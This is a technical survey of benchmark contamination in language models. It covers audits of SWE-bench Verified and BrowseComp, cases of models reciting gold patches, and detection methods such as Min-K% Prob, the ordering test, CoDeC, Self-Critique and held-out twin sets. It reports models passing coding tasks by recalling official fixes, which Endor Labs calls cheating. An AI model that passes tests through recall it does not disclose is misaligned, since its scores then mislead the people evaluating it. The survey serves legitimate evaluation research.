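OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) has more direct evidence of inflation. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty tasks from the original SWE-bench. The 2026 report says that many faulty tasks remained and that models had seen some of the solutions.

The first part of the audit covered 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%) that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way, and in 18.8% they checked for something that the task description didn't mention. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, but that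 name isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses another name fails.

When a test requires a detail that the task doesn't state, a model can pass only by guessing the detail or already knowing it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had such a parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". The task's code predates version 4.1, so the model was using its knowledge of how Django's developers later solved the problem.

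The model could have known this without seeing the benchmark, because Django's release notes describe the parameter. The knowledge still inflates the score, which should reflect what a model can do with the issue and the code. OpenAI shows GPT-5.2's reasoning for only one of the 31 tasks, so the model may have passed some of the others by guessing well.

OpenAI then checked how widespread the exposure was by having GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw out any knowledge of the task from the other model. It could change its questions, the system prompt and the opening words of the other model's reply, depending on what had worked so far.

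After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained, on a scale from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 had the solution and could have given it away in a question, so another judge checked whether it had in the cases rated "strong". People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of a Django task and wrote out the gold patch, including the line numbers and the new pattern for valid usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. GPT-5.2 received a task ID and part of a sentence from the issue, and wrote the two lines that the gold patch adds to Django's login code.

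### When recall changes the result

These recitations are hard to explain without exposure, but none of the three would have helped much in the test. The gold patch for the Astropy task only deletes code, and Claude Opus 4.5 recited the deleted lines, which it would have found in the file. The task description that Gemini 3 Flash recited already contains the new pattern, so anyone who had read the description could have written the fix.

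GPT-5.2 recalled the right two lines but put them in the wrong place. The gold patch first checks whether the username was passed under another name, such as "email", and rejects the login only if it is still missing. GPT-5.2's version rejects the login before that check, so it would turn away valid users. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's version as the exact gold patch, but it would probably have failed the tests that check whether a patch breaks existing behavior.

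Recall adds nothing on tasks the model could have solved anyway, so it raises scores most on very hard tasks and on tasks with missing information. If GPT-5.2 would have failed all 31 of the nearly impossible tasks without recall, then recall on those tasks added 6.2 percentage points to its score.

OpenAI also states that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but it gives no figures. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended using SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks from Scale AI, instead. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases of recall on SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

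### Checking each patch for copying

Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the Mythos Preview system card, published in April 2026, Anthropic reported an audit of whether recall explained the lead.

A Claude model compared the gold patch with every patch that the tested models had written, and estimated the probability that each solution was memorised. Shared code alone is weak evidence, because many bugs have one natural fix. Two programmers who need to stop a function when the password is missing may well write the same line. A matching comment is stronger evidence, because the program works without it and people could word it in many ways.

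Suppose a line appears in 90% of recalled patches and 60% of patches written without recall. Finding it multiplies the odds of recall by only 1.5. If a comment appears in 30% of recalled patches but only 0.1% of the others, finding it multiplies the odds by 300. Anthropic told the auditing model to discount any overlap that a competent solver would produce, and to look for distinctive comments and for identical code where other solutions were possible. A simpler program also flagged patches that shared a lot of comment text with the gold patch.

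If any attempt by any of the models looked memorised, Anthropic removed that problem for all of them. Suppose a new model solves 90 of 100 problems and an old model solves 75. The filter flags ten problems. The new model had solved all ten of them, and the old model had solved three. On the remaining 90 problems, the new model scores 80/90, or 88.9%, and the old model scores 72/90, or 80%, so the new model's lead shrinks from 15 points to 8.9.

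The result depends on how high the estimated probability must be before a problem is removed, so Anthropic repeated the calculation over the whole range of thresholds. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead throughout. Its original leads over Opus 4.6 were 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 9.5 on a version with nine programming languages, and 24.4 on SWE-bench Pro. A threshold of 0.7 removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each benchmark and narrowed these leads by at most 3.5 points, leaving at least 6 points on each.

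Some signs of recall remained. When Anthropic put the flagged problems back, the older models' scores fell but Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic notes that this fits with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder problems. In another case, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then wrote a final patch with exactly the same helper functions as the gold patch. That recall probably didn't affect the score, because the model already had a solution.

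The audit can detect only copying that is visible in the code. A model that remembers which approach works and writes it in its own way will appear to have solved the problem. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the auditing model is wrong. It could estimate how often the auditor falsely flags copying by running it on patches from people who had never seen the official fixes. Anthropic cites similar gains on internal benchmarks that are not in any training data as further support, but outsiders can't check those.

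The two audits are compatible. OpenAI examined whether exposure had inflated scores on SWE-bench Verified, while Anthropic checked whether exposure explained one model's lead over another. Recall could have raised all the scores without producing the lead.

Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% is surprisingly high for a benchmark with so many faulty tasks. A model that failed all 82 faulty tasks and solved everything else would score 83.6%. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 tasks in total, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82. Either many of those tasks are easier than OpenAI's reviewers thought, or the model had information that wasn't in the issue or the code. Its lead on SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI found less recall, is better evidence of an improvement in programming.

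### Web questions without web access

BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, so a model that can't search should rarely know the answers. Claude Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search tools. Some answers have leaked online, and Anthropic thought they had probably entered the training data. To estimate the effect, Anthropic ran the model without tools and with thinking turned off, and it still answered 24.0% of the questions correctly.

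Not all of these answers were memorised. Some responses were more than 5,000 tokens long, and in them the model worked through the possibilities using what it already knew. Among the shorter responses, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation. The limit is rough because some short answers may come from ordinary knowledge, while the figure leaves out anything the model recalled during a long response.

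Even if the model had memorised 15.1% of the answers, its score would be inflated by less than that, because it could have found many of them by searching. If the memorised questions are a random sample, clean accuracy is (0.869 − 0.151) / (1 − 0.151), or 84.6%, so the inflation is 2.3 points. Clean accuracy would be as low as 71.8% only if the model would have failed every memorised question without recall.

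If the score is inflated by 2 or 3 points, that matters little for judging how well the model searches, but a lot for comparing it with similar models. Opus 4.6, for example, scored 83.7%, only 3.2 points less. Anthropic doesn't report a score for Opus 4.6 without tools, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from recall.

### Making a model answer immediately

Switching off the thinking mode didn't stop Mythos Preview from reasoning in its reply. The Zero-CoT Probe, which Lan and colleagues introduced in May 2026, prevents reasoning in the reply too. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. With an open model, the tester starts the reply with "The final answer is", so the model has to give its answer next. A model that has memorised the answer can still give it.

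Some models can solve problems without writing any steps, so the tester also runs re-skinned versions with new numbers. In one GSM8K problem, a stack of six books is 12 inches thick and each inch holds 80 pages, so each book has 160 pages. The re-skinned version has five notebooks in a 15-inch stack with 90 pages per inch, so the answer is 270. A higher score on the original problems than on the re-skinned ones is a sign of recall.

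Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math got 49.3% of the MATH training problems right, but only 31.3% when their numbers were changed. It got 43.1% right when the problems were paraphrased with their original numbers, so most of the 18-point gap remained after rewording. As a control, Lan and colleagues used GSM1K, a set of school maths problems published after the model's training. The model scored 23.3% on the originals and 22.2% on the versions with changed numbers, which shows that new numbers alone don't cause a large drop.

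The altered problems also seem to be about as hard as the originals. Five students each judged 20 pairs of problems from GSM8K and 20 from MATH. They rated 93% of the GSM8K pairs and 94% of the MATH pairs as equally difficult.

Lan and colleagues turn the difference into a score that they call Contamination Confidence. They first calculate p, the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no contamination. For values of p below 0.37, the score is

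B / (B + 1), where B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

For larger values of p, the score is 0.5. B is an upper limit on how strongly the result favours contamination, so the score is the highest probability of contamination that the data can support if the tester starts from even odds. If p is 0.05, B is 2.5 and the score is 0.71. If p is 0.01, B is 8.0 and the score is 0.89.

The paper also presents this score as a measure of how severe the contamination is, but the difference in accuracy is a better guide because the score depends strongly on the number of questions. In one experiment with 50 questions, a contaminated model did 10 points better on the originals, which gave a score of 0.58. With 500 questions, the difference was only 8.2 points, but the score was 0.999.

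Even that difference doesn't show how much an ordinary test score is inflated. When Qwen2.5-Math could write out its reasoning, it got 95.8% on the GSM8K problems from its training data and 96.2% on the altered versions. Lan and colleagues say the reasoning hid the memorisation. But the scores also mean memorisation didn't raise the result, because the model could solve nearly all the problems anyway.

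On harder problems, recall can raise the ordinary score. Lan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math on six paraphrases of each problem in half of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. Its accuracy with reasoning rose significantly on that half and hardly changed on the other. The probe also detected the exposure. Without reasoning, the model scored 26.7% on a sample of 1,000 problems from the exposed half and 16.7% on altered versions of the same problems.

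This probe can detect a memorised final answer, whereas sampling at a high temperature exposes only recited solutions. It is harder to use on commercial models, because the tester often can't write the start of the reply and has to ask for an immediate answer instead. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 complied on at least 92% of MATH-500 problems. GPT-4o scored 38.0% on the original problems and 32.9% on the altered versions, which suggests some recall. GPT-5.1 scored 39.6% and 37.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Lan and colleagues warn that such requests may work less well on future models.

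Both GPT models also answered more than half of the altered GSM8K problems correctly without writing any steps. A right answer without reasoning that leads to it, like the 237 in the AIME example, therefore does not by itself prove recall.

### What developers report now

Developers have continued to screen for memorised patches, but they publish few details. Anthropic says in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 holds when problems that show signs of memorisation are excluded. In a personal blog post, ddxgz objects that Anthropic still reports the unfiltered SWE-bench Pro score of 64.3%, and neither names the flagged problems nor gives the score without them. ddxgz also notes that OpenAI raised the problem of memorisation when it released GPT-5.5 but did not disclose whether its own model showed signs of it.

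In May 2026, Anthropic referred readers of the Claude Opus 4.8 system card to its earlier description of its screening. It ran BrowseComp only with tools this time and blocked more websites. Blocking websites keeps a model from looking up leaked answers but doesn't affect what it remembers. For mathematics, Anthropic used problems from March and April 2026 to avoid overlap with the training data.

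Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 had sections on SWE-bench Verified and BrowseComp. The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has neither, although Anthropic still reports SWE-bench Pro. Recall may not be the only reason Anthropic dropped them, since scores on both benchmarks were close to the maximum.

Other benchmarks built from real bug fixes have the same problem. Endor Labs, a software security company, tests whether models can write working, secure code. It confirmed that Claude Fable 5 did what the company calls cheating on 38 of 200 tasks, almost always by recalling the project's official fix. Endor Labs had already tightened its instructions to prevent cheating, but points out that no instruction can stop a model from remembering a fix.

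## Testing the probabilities a model gives to test items

Training on a test item may affect the probabilities a model calculates, even if the model never writes out the item's text or shows obvious recall in an answer. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and it can do the same at each point in a text it is given. Training on a text makes each of its tokens more probable after the ones before it, so a model that gives unusually high probabilities to a benchmark's wording may have been trained on that wording.

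Membership inference means trying to judge whether a particular text was in a model's training data. This is difficult because a text can be easy to predict without having been there. A model will give "The capital of France is Paris" a high probability even if it was never trained on a benchmark that contains the sentence.

### The least likely tokens

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, introduced Min-K% Prob, which uses only the tokens that the model finds hardest to predict. Most tokens in a question are easy to guess from their context, but a particular name or number usually isn't, unless the model has seen it there before. The score for a text x is

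Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the sum covers the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and E is the number of those tokens. Shi and colleagues set k to 20, so only two tokens count in an item of ten. If the model gives those two tokens probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, their natural logarithms are −4.6 and −3.2, and the score is −3.9. If it gives them 0.2 and 0.3, the score is −1.4. The tester chooses a threshold and treats texts that score above it as seen.

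Shi and colleagues tested the method on WikiMIA, which contains 394 old Wikipedia pages about events and 394 pages about events from 2023 onwards. They used five open models that had probably trained on the old pages and could not have trained on the new ones. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it (0.5 for guessing). Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72, compared with 0.67 for perplexity, which uses all the tokens.

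It did better on test items that the researchers had planted. They trained LLaMA 7B further on 27 million tokens that included 200 items from each of four datasets. Its average AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.84 for perplexity. Detection was easy under these conditions, since 27 million tokens is a millionth of the text that Soofi S trained on and no further training followed. The result also depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. At a tenth of the original rate, the AUC on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, fell from 0.91 to 0.64.

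### When seen and unseen texts differ

WikiMIA's old and new pages differ in date and topic as well as in whether the models had seen them. A page about a 2023 tournament contains names and events that appear nowhere in an older model's training data, so the model will predict its text poorly. A high AUC may therefore reflect the dates and topics of the pages. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reports that Das and colleagues showed this problem in several such collections by separating the two groups with a classifier that never used the model under test.

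Braun repeated the check on WikiMIA with features such as text length, punctuation and short runs of characters, along with another model's probabilities. The classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 86% without using anything the tested model had computed. Shi and colleagues' results may show the same problem. When they paraphrased the pages, the average AUC of Min-K% Prob barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.71. Paraphrasing should weaken a test that relies on memorised wording, but it doesn't change a page's topic or date.

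Membership inference does far worse when the seen and unseen texts come from the same source. Braun reports that Duan and colleagues tested open Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, on training and test portions of the same corpus and found that the methods did barely better than chance. They attribute this to the size of the corpus, which the models read only about once, and to near-duplicates, which make seen and unseen texts harder to tell apart. In *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026) cite work by Fu and colleagues as further evidence that membership inference signals may become much less informative at pretraining scale. Tests on the Hubble models gave a similar result for items that appeared once in the training data.

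A weak signal can still be useful across a whole dataset. An AUC of 0.54 is almost useless for judging one item, but with 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen items it is about three standard errors above chance. It is hard to find unseen items that differ from the benchmark in no other way. A developer who spikes the training data has such items and can use them to calibrate the scores, but outsiders usually have none.

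### Published order against shuffled order

The ordering test needs no unseen items because it compares the probability a model gives a benchmark in its published order with the probability it gives shuffled copies. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* for benchmarks whose items have no natural order. Question 17 in such a benchmark doesn't help predict question 18, so a model that hasn't seen the benchmark should not systematically give the published order a higher probability. A model that has memorised the file may give question 18 a higher probability when it follows question 17, much as ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued HumanEval in the original order.

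The tester joins the items into one long text in their published order and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the tokens. The tester then shuffles the items, without changing any of their wording, and calculates the total again. After m shuffles, the p-value is

p = (h + 1) / (m + 1)

where h is the number of shuffled versions that the model finds more probable than the published one. If two out of 99 shuffles score higher, p is 3/100, or 0.03.

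For a model that was not trained on the file, the published order is just another random order. Among 100 orders, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top five. A tester who flags a model when p is at most 0.05 will therefore flag no more than 5% of unexposed models. This doesn't depend on how the model works. It may give higher probability to some questions when they follow certain others, but this affects the shuffled orders too.

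The guarantee holds only if the items have no natural order. If the benchmark's maker sorted the questions by difficulty or grouped similar ones, even an unexposed model could give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues found this problem in MMLU, whose questions come in 57 separate files. They excluded 14 of the files because the test gave positive results on them for models that had not trained on MMLU. They recommend that benchmark makers shuffle their items before publication and state that they did.

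This version also needs a very large number of shuffles to produce strong evidence, because p can't fall below 1/(m + 1). Oren and colleagues therefore divide the file into groups of consecutive items and shuffle only within each group. For group i, they calculate

sᵢ = log-probability of the published order − average log-probability of the shuffled orders

and use a t-test, as STAMP does for watermarked items, to check whether the average of these differences is above zero. The false-alarm rate is then approximate, but the model only has to prefer the published order slightly and consistently, instead of ranking it above nearly every shuffle.

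To see how many times a test set must appear in training data to be detected, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, and added ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 items each to the data. The grouped test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less. It missed all three that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. In further runs, it detected some of the sets at two copies and became reliable at around four copies.

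Oren and colleagues also audited LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on the easier part of ARC. They treat this result as borderline, since about 30 tests of clean models would have about a 3% chance of producing at least one p-value that low.

A clean result rules out very little, because the test detects contamination only if the model read many of the items one after another in the published order. The model never sees that order if items leak one at a time through forum posts and blogs, or if a developer shuffles them before training, which is common with question sets. Rewording also weakens the test, since the tokens it measures are no longer those the model memorised. The test would probably have missed the paraphrased GPQA questions in Soofi S's data. Even a very low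 p-value shows only that the model saw the file, not how much its score rose.

### Confidence with another item in the prompt

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDeC, a method that compares how well a model predicts an item alone with how well it predicts the same item when another from the same dataset is placed before it. If the dataset is new to the model, the extra item provides information about style and format, so the model's predictions should improve. If the model has already learned the dataset well, the extra item adds little information and may disrupt the model's recall of the exact text.

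For each item, the tester calculates the average log-probability of its tokens with and without the extra item, then subtracts the figure without it from the figure with it. If adding the extra item raises the average from −2.0 to −1.7, the difference is 0.3, and if it lowers the average from −0.5 to −0.6, the difference is −0.1. The CoDeC score is the share of items with a negative difference, so a dataset in which 15 of 100 items become harder to predict scores 15%. About 100 items are enough for a stable score.

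Zawalski and colleagues tested 13 models whose training data is public, comparing datasets the models had trained on with datasets published after training ended. With each dataset counted as one case, CoDeC separated the two groups with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% Prob and 75.7% for average token probability.

Those figures may partly reflect the same problem as WikiMIA. The unseen group consisted of newer benchmarks, news and websites, so it differed from the training data in both date and type. An extra example also helps a model more with a uniform set of school maths problems than with a varied collection of web pages, whether or not the model has seen them. Zawalski and colleagues found that the variety within a dataset explained only part of the differences in score.

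The other experiments with CoDeC are more convincing because they track the same datasets through training. Training four models on one dataset at a time always raised the CoDeC score for that dataset above 90%. Training on altered versions of MMLU also raised the score for the original questions, so CoDeC can detect some exposure that the ordering test would miss.

However, a high score doesn't show that particular items leaked. A model trained on some MMLU questions also got a high score on MMLU questions it had not seen. In the open model OLMo 7B, the scores for datasets in the training data rose sharply between training steps 1,000 and 10,000, out of 477,000. By step 10,000, the model had read only about 2% of its training text, so it had probably not yet seen most of the tested items. It must have been learning what each dataset was like.

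CoDeC is therefore better seen as a measure of how familiar a model is with a type of test. That can be useful, since practice on some MuSR stories inflated scores on the others. But a developer who trains a model only on a benchmark's official practice questions may also get a high CoDeC score. Zawalski and colleagues accept that a high score doesn't prove exposure. They treat scores above 80% as a warning and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset, because CoDeC scores can reach 60% even on datasets a model hasn't seen.

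Zawalski and colleagues also tested more than 40 recent models on common benchmarks. Most had contamination scores well below the warning level, and the largest models generally had very low scores. They take this as a sign that large models generalise more and memorise less. But large models may also be better at learning from the extra example, which would lower their scores even if they had memorised just as much.

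### Probing the model's internal activations

Exposure might leave traces inside a model that don't affect its output probabilities. At each layer, the model represents a text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to separate seen from unseen items using those numbers.

Braun describes an earlier probe by Liu and colleagues that reached an AUC of 0.70 on WikiMIA, where dates and topics can reveal whether a text was in the training data. On models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated, the probe's AUC was only 0.54 for items that appeared once and 0.52 for items that appeared twice. Min-K% Prob scored 0.48 and 0.50 on the same items.

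In August 2026, Braun published a method meant to remove the influence of such nuisance differences. It needs a set of unseen items that closely match the suspected ones. The probe reads the activations at the end of each question, before the answer, so that it can't simply detect whether the model finds the gold answer plausible. A second classifier tries to separate the two sets using only nuisance features, such as text length and wording. Excess separability at a given layer is

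probe accuracy − nuisance classifier accuracy

This difference was unusable on its own. In simulations without contamination, the false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 99% as the number of nuisance features grew from 96 to 1,200. The extra features made the nuisance classifier less accurate, so the probe's advantage looked larger.

Braun therefore measures how the probe's accuracy changes across layers by taking a weighted sum of the accuracies, with weights that add up to zero. With three layers and weights of −1, 0 and 1, accuracies of 60%, 62% and 65% give 5 points. Subtracting the nuisance classifier's accuracy from every layer would not change this result. But the probe can also detect ordinary differences in wording more easily at some layers than at others. To correct for this, Braun splits a group of unseen items into two halves that differ in wording, repeats the calculation, and subtracts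 the result. If the halves give 3 points, the corrected result is 2 points.

The method detected no contamination. Its result on WikiMIA was inconclusive because the nuisance classifier was too accurate. For two small Pythia models, it detected no difference between training and validation texts from the same sources.

The fairest trial used a model that Oren and colleagues had trained on randomly chosen items from PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. One version had seen the items seven times and another 50 times. Only one of four tests gave a low p-value (0.0075), and it was for the version that had seen the items seven times, although 50 repetitions should be easier to detect. The correction from the two halves also varied a lot depending on how Braun divided the items. Once Braun included that uncertainty, the p-value rose to 0.0745.

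The ordering test detected PIQA at 50 copies with a p-value too small for the software to distinguish from zero, so the model had learned something from them. This probe is not yet a working detector, though a more sensitive one might still find a trace of what the model learned.

### Exposure before and during reinforcement learning

Post-training for reasoning models usually has two stages. The model first learns to imitate worked solutions. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and training makes solutions like those that reach the right answer more likely.

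Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions to which they had added half of the questions from six benchmarks. The model scored an average of 8.8 points higher than a copy trained without those questions. After this stage of training, a test based on average token probability distinguished the added questions from the other half with an AUC of 0.75.

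After reinforcement learning on unrelated problems, the AUC fell to 0.61, and with more training it approached chance. Most of the score inflation remained, with the exposed model still scoring 5.0 points higher than a clean copy that had also gone through reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues found that this training made the probabilities for seen and unseen questions more alike, and they trace the change to part of the update rule that many reinforcement learning algorithms share. Ordinary training on more worked solutions did not have this effect.

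The tests did even worse when the exposure came after a model had learned to reason. In one case, the model's average benchmark score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%. Across the models tested, the method that had worked best before averaged an AUC of only 0.59. The models had also become more confident on the unseen half of each benchmark, so comparing the halves revealed little. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned ways of reasoning that carried over to similar questions, instead of memorising particular solutions.

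Test questions can also leak into reinforcement learning. The model doesn't train on a fixed solution there, so no particular text should become more probable. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, developed a method called Self-Critique for this case. It uses models' tendency to settle on one line of reasoning for problems that earned them rewards.

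The tester has the model solve a problem, shows it its own solution, and asks for a different one. For each token in both responses, the tester calculates the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) × log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of each token v that could have come next. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain and 0.69 if it is split evenly between two tokens. The tester then compares the two sequences of entropies using cosine similarity, which is 1 if they rise and fall in the same proportions, and multiplies the result by the length of the shorter response divided by that of the longer. A similarity of 0.9 between responses of 400 and 500 tokens gives a score of 0.72. A high score suggests that the model couldn't leave its first line of reasoning, and so may have trained on the problem.

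Tao and colleagues tested this on problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 and on two sets of logic puzzles. The average AUC was 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, while five older methods averaged between 0.42 and 0.59. The new method does better, but not well enough to judge single problems. The AIME results are also uncertain, because each year's set has only 30 problems, which gives the AUC a standard error of about 0.1. A problem with only one natural solution could cause a false alarm, since even a model that had never seen the problem would have trouble finding another solution.

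Exposure to test questions during reinforcement learning may also raise scores less. When Wang and colleagues added test questions only to a short run of reinforcement learning, scores were not significantly higher than after the same training on clean problems. Longer training could have a larger effect.

### What access each test needs

| Test | Access to the model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
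| Min-K% Prob | Probabilities for text the tester supplies | Comparable unseen texts to set the threshold |
| Ordering test | Probabilities for text the tester supplies | Items with no natural order |
| CoDeC | Probabilities for text the tester supplies | Ideally, other models' scores on the same dataset |
| Excess separability | Internal activations | Twice as many matched unseen items as suspected ones |
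| Self-Critique | Responses with the probabilities of the likeliest tokens | Known clean problems to set the threshold |

Anyone who meets the other requirements can run these tests on an open model. Many commercial services don't give probabilities for text that the user supplies, which rules out the first three tests, and outsiders can't see a closed model's activations. Some services do return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position in a response, which is enough for Self-Critique. Its AUC on AIME 2025 was 0.70 with the top three tokens and 0.72 with the top 50. But a service that hides the model's reasoning also hides most of the tokens that the method needs to compare.

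## Comparing scores on published and unseen questions

A tester who can see only a model's answers can still estimate how much exposure to the published questions raised its score by also testing it on questions it can't have seen. If the two sets are equally difficult, the estimate is the score on the published set minus the score on the unseen set. This can work even if the model trained on paraphrases, which defeat most tests based on wording or probabilities.

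The unseen questions can come from three sources. Researchers can write a held-out twin, a new, unpublished set that matches the benchmark in content and difficulty. A benchmark's maker can publish some questions and keep the rest as a private split. A tester can use questions written after the model's training data ended, such as those from a recent contest. Program-generated variants are new too, but they keep the original problem's method, which the model may have memorised.

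### GSM1K, a twin for GSM8K

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues built GSM1K, a new benchmark designed to match GSM8K. They took the idea from Benjamin Recht and colleagues, who made new versions of two image benchmarks in 2019.

People wrote all the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and wrote a new one that took that many steps too. Other people solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers differed. This check and a final audit cut 2,108 problems to 1,375. The answers still tended to be slightly larger than in GSM8K, so the team removed more problems until the sizes matched as closely as possible, which left 1,205.

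The team then checked how closely GSM1K matched GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1K picked out the odd one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1K problems, so GSM1K may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training text predates GSM8K's publication, scored about the same on both sets.

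The model with the largest gap in the 2024 tests scored 8 points lower on GSM1K, a matched set of new problems, than on GSM8K. Almost every version of Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's models did worse on GSM1K, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no gap. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a gap didn't mean that a model could only recall answers.

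The leading models may have had no gap because their developers filtered the training data better, or because the models could solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A leak would also raise a strong model's score less.

### The gap and the probability of the published text

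If memorisation caused the gaps, the models with the largest gaps should give GSM8K's text the highest probabilities. Zhang and colleagues measured these probabilities as the average log-probability per character, which is comparable between models that split text into tokens differently.

The rank correlation between this measure and the gap was 0.36 (p = 0.03), so memorisation probably explains some of the gaps but leaves much unexplained. Two versions of Mixtral-8x22b had the lowest and highest log-probabilities, yet their gaps were similar. The Llemma models gave the text high probabilities and had almost no gap. Their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, but these evidently did little to raise the models' scores.

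Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps but assigned GSM8K's text a fairly low probability. Its training used a second model to reward good reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may have passed on information about GSM8K's solutions without the problems themselves. A developer can also produce a gap by collecting training data similar to the benchmark, or by testing many versions of a model and releasing the one with the best score. Comparing scores detects inflation from all of these causes but doesn't show which one produced it.

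### How many questions a comparison needs

The two sets contain different questions, so a tester can't pair the results as in a paraphrase test. If a model scores p₁ on n₁ published questions and p₂ on n₂ unseen ones, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Suppose a model scores 80% on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems and 75% on GSM1K's 1,205. The standard error of the difference is 1.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval is 1.7 to 8.3 points. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the inflation could be anywhere from slight to serious.

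| Questions in each set | 95% interval for a measured gap of 5 points (80% and 75%) | Smallest true gap the test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −16 to 26 | 33 points |
| 100 | −7 to 17 | 18 points |
| 500 | 0 to 10 | 7.5 points |
| 1,100 | 1.5 to 8.5 | 5 points |

To detect a five-point gap reliably at these scores, a tester therefore needs about 1,100 questions in each set. About 430 are enough if the scores are 95% and 90%, because results vary less near the top of the scale. If the new set is harder, by 3 points for example, adding questions won't remove that difference from the measured gap.

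### Testing whether two sets are alike

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, propose four tests that a new set must pass before anyone treats it as a twin. They call such a set a retro-holdout, because its makers write it after the benchmark's release. It fails if any test finds a significant difference between the two sets:

- Models trained before the benchmark's release must score about the same on both sets.
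- A language model trained to tell items from the two sets apart must do no better than chance on items it hasn't seen.
- The items must be about as similar to one another in meaning as random samples from the combined sets. A program measures this by turning each item into a list of numbers and comparing the lists.
- People who see two published items and a new one must do no better than chance at picking out the new one.

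They applied the tests to TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. They could make a twin for only part of it. Many of the questions were kept because a version of GPT-3 got them wrong, and that version is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the selection.

The new set, Retro-Misconceptions, passed all four tests after repeated revision. The trained classifier was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and people picked out the new item in 31.3% of 230 trials, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The researchers then tested 20 models and found score inflation of up to 16 points, with 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B.

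Passing the tests doesn't prove that the sets are equally difficult. If people could pick out the new item 38% of the time, a test with 230 trials would fail to detect it more often than not. The difficulty test is the most important and the hardest to do well, because the old models are weak. Haimes and colleagues compare them to a primary school pupil, who would do equally badly on a secondary school exam and a university exam. For two of the three old models, the measured difference between the sets was also uncertain by 7 to 8 points. The largest gaps are still convincing, but a gap of 8 points could partly reflect a harder set.

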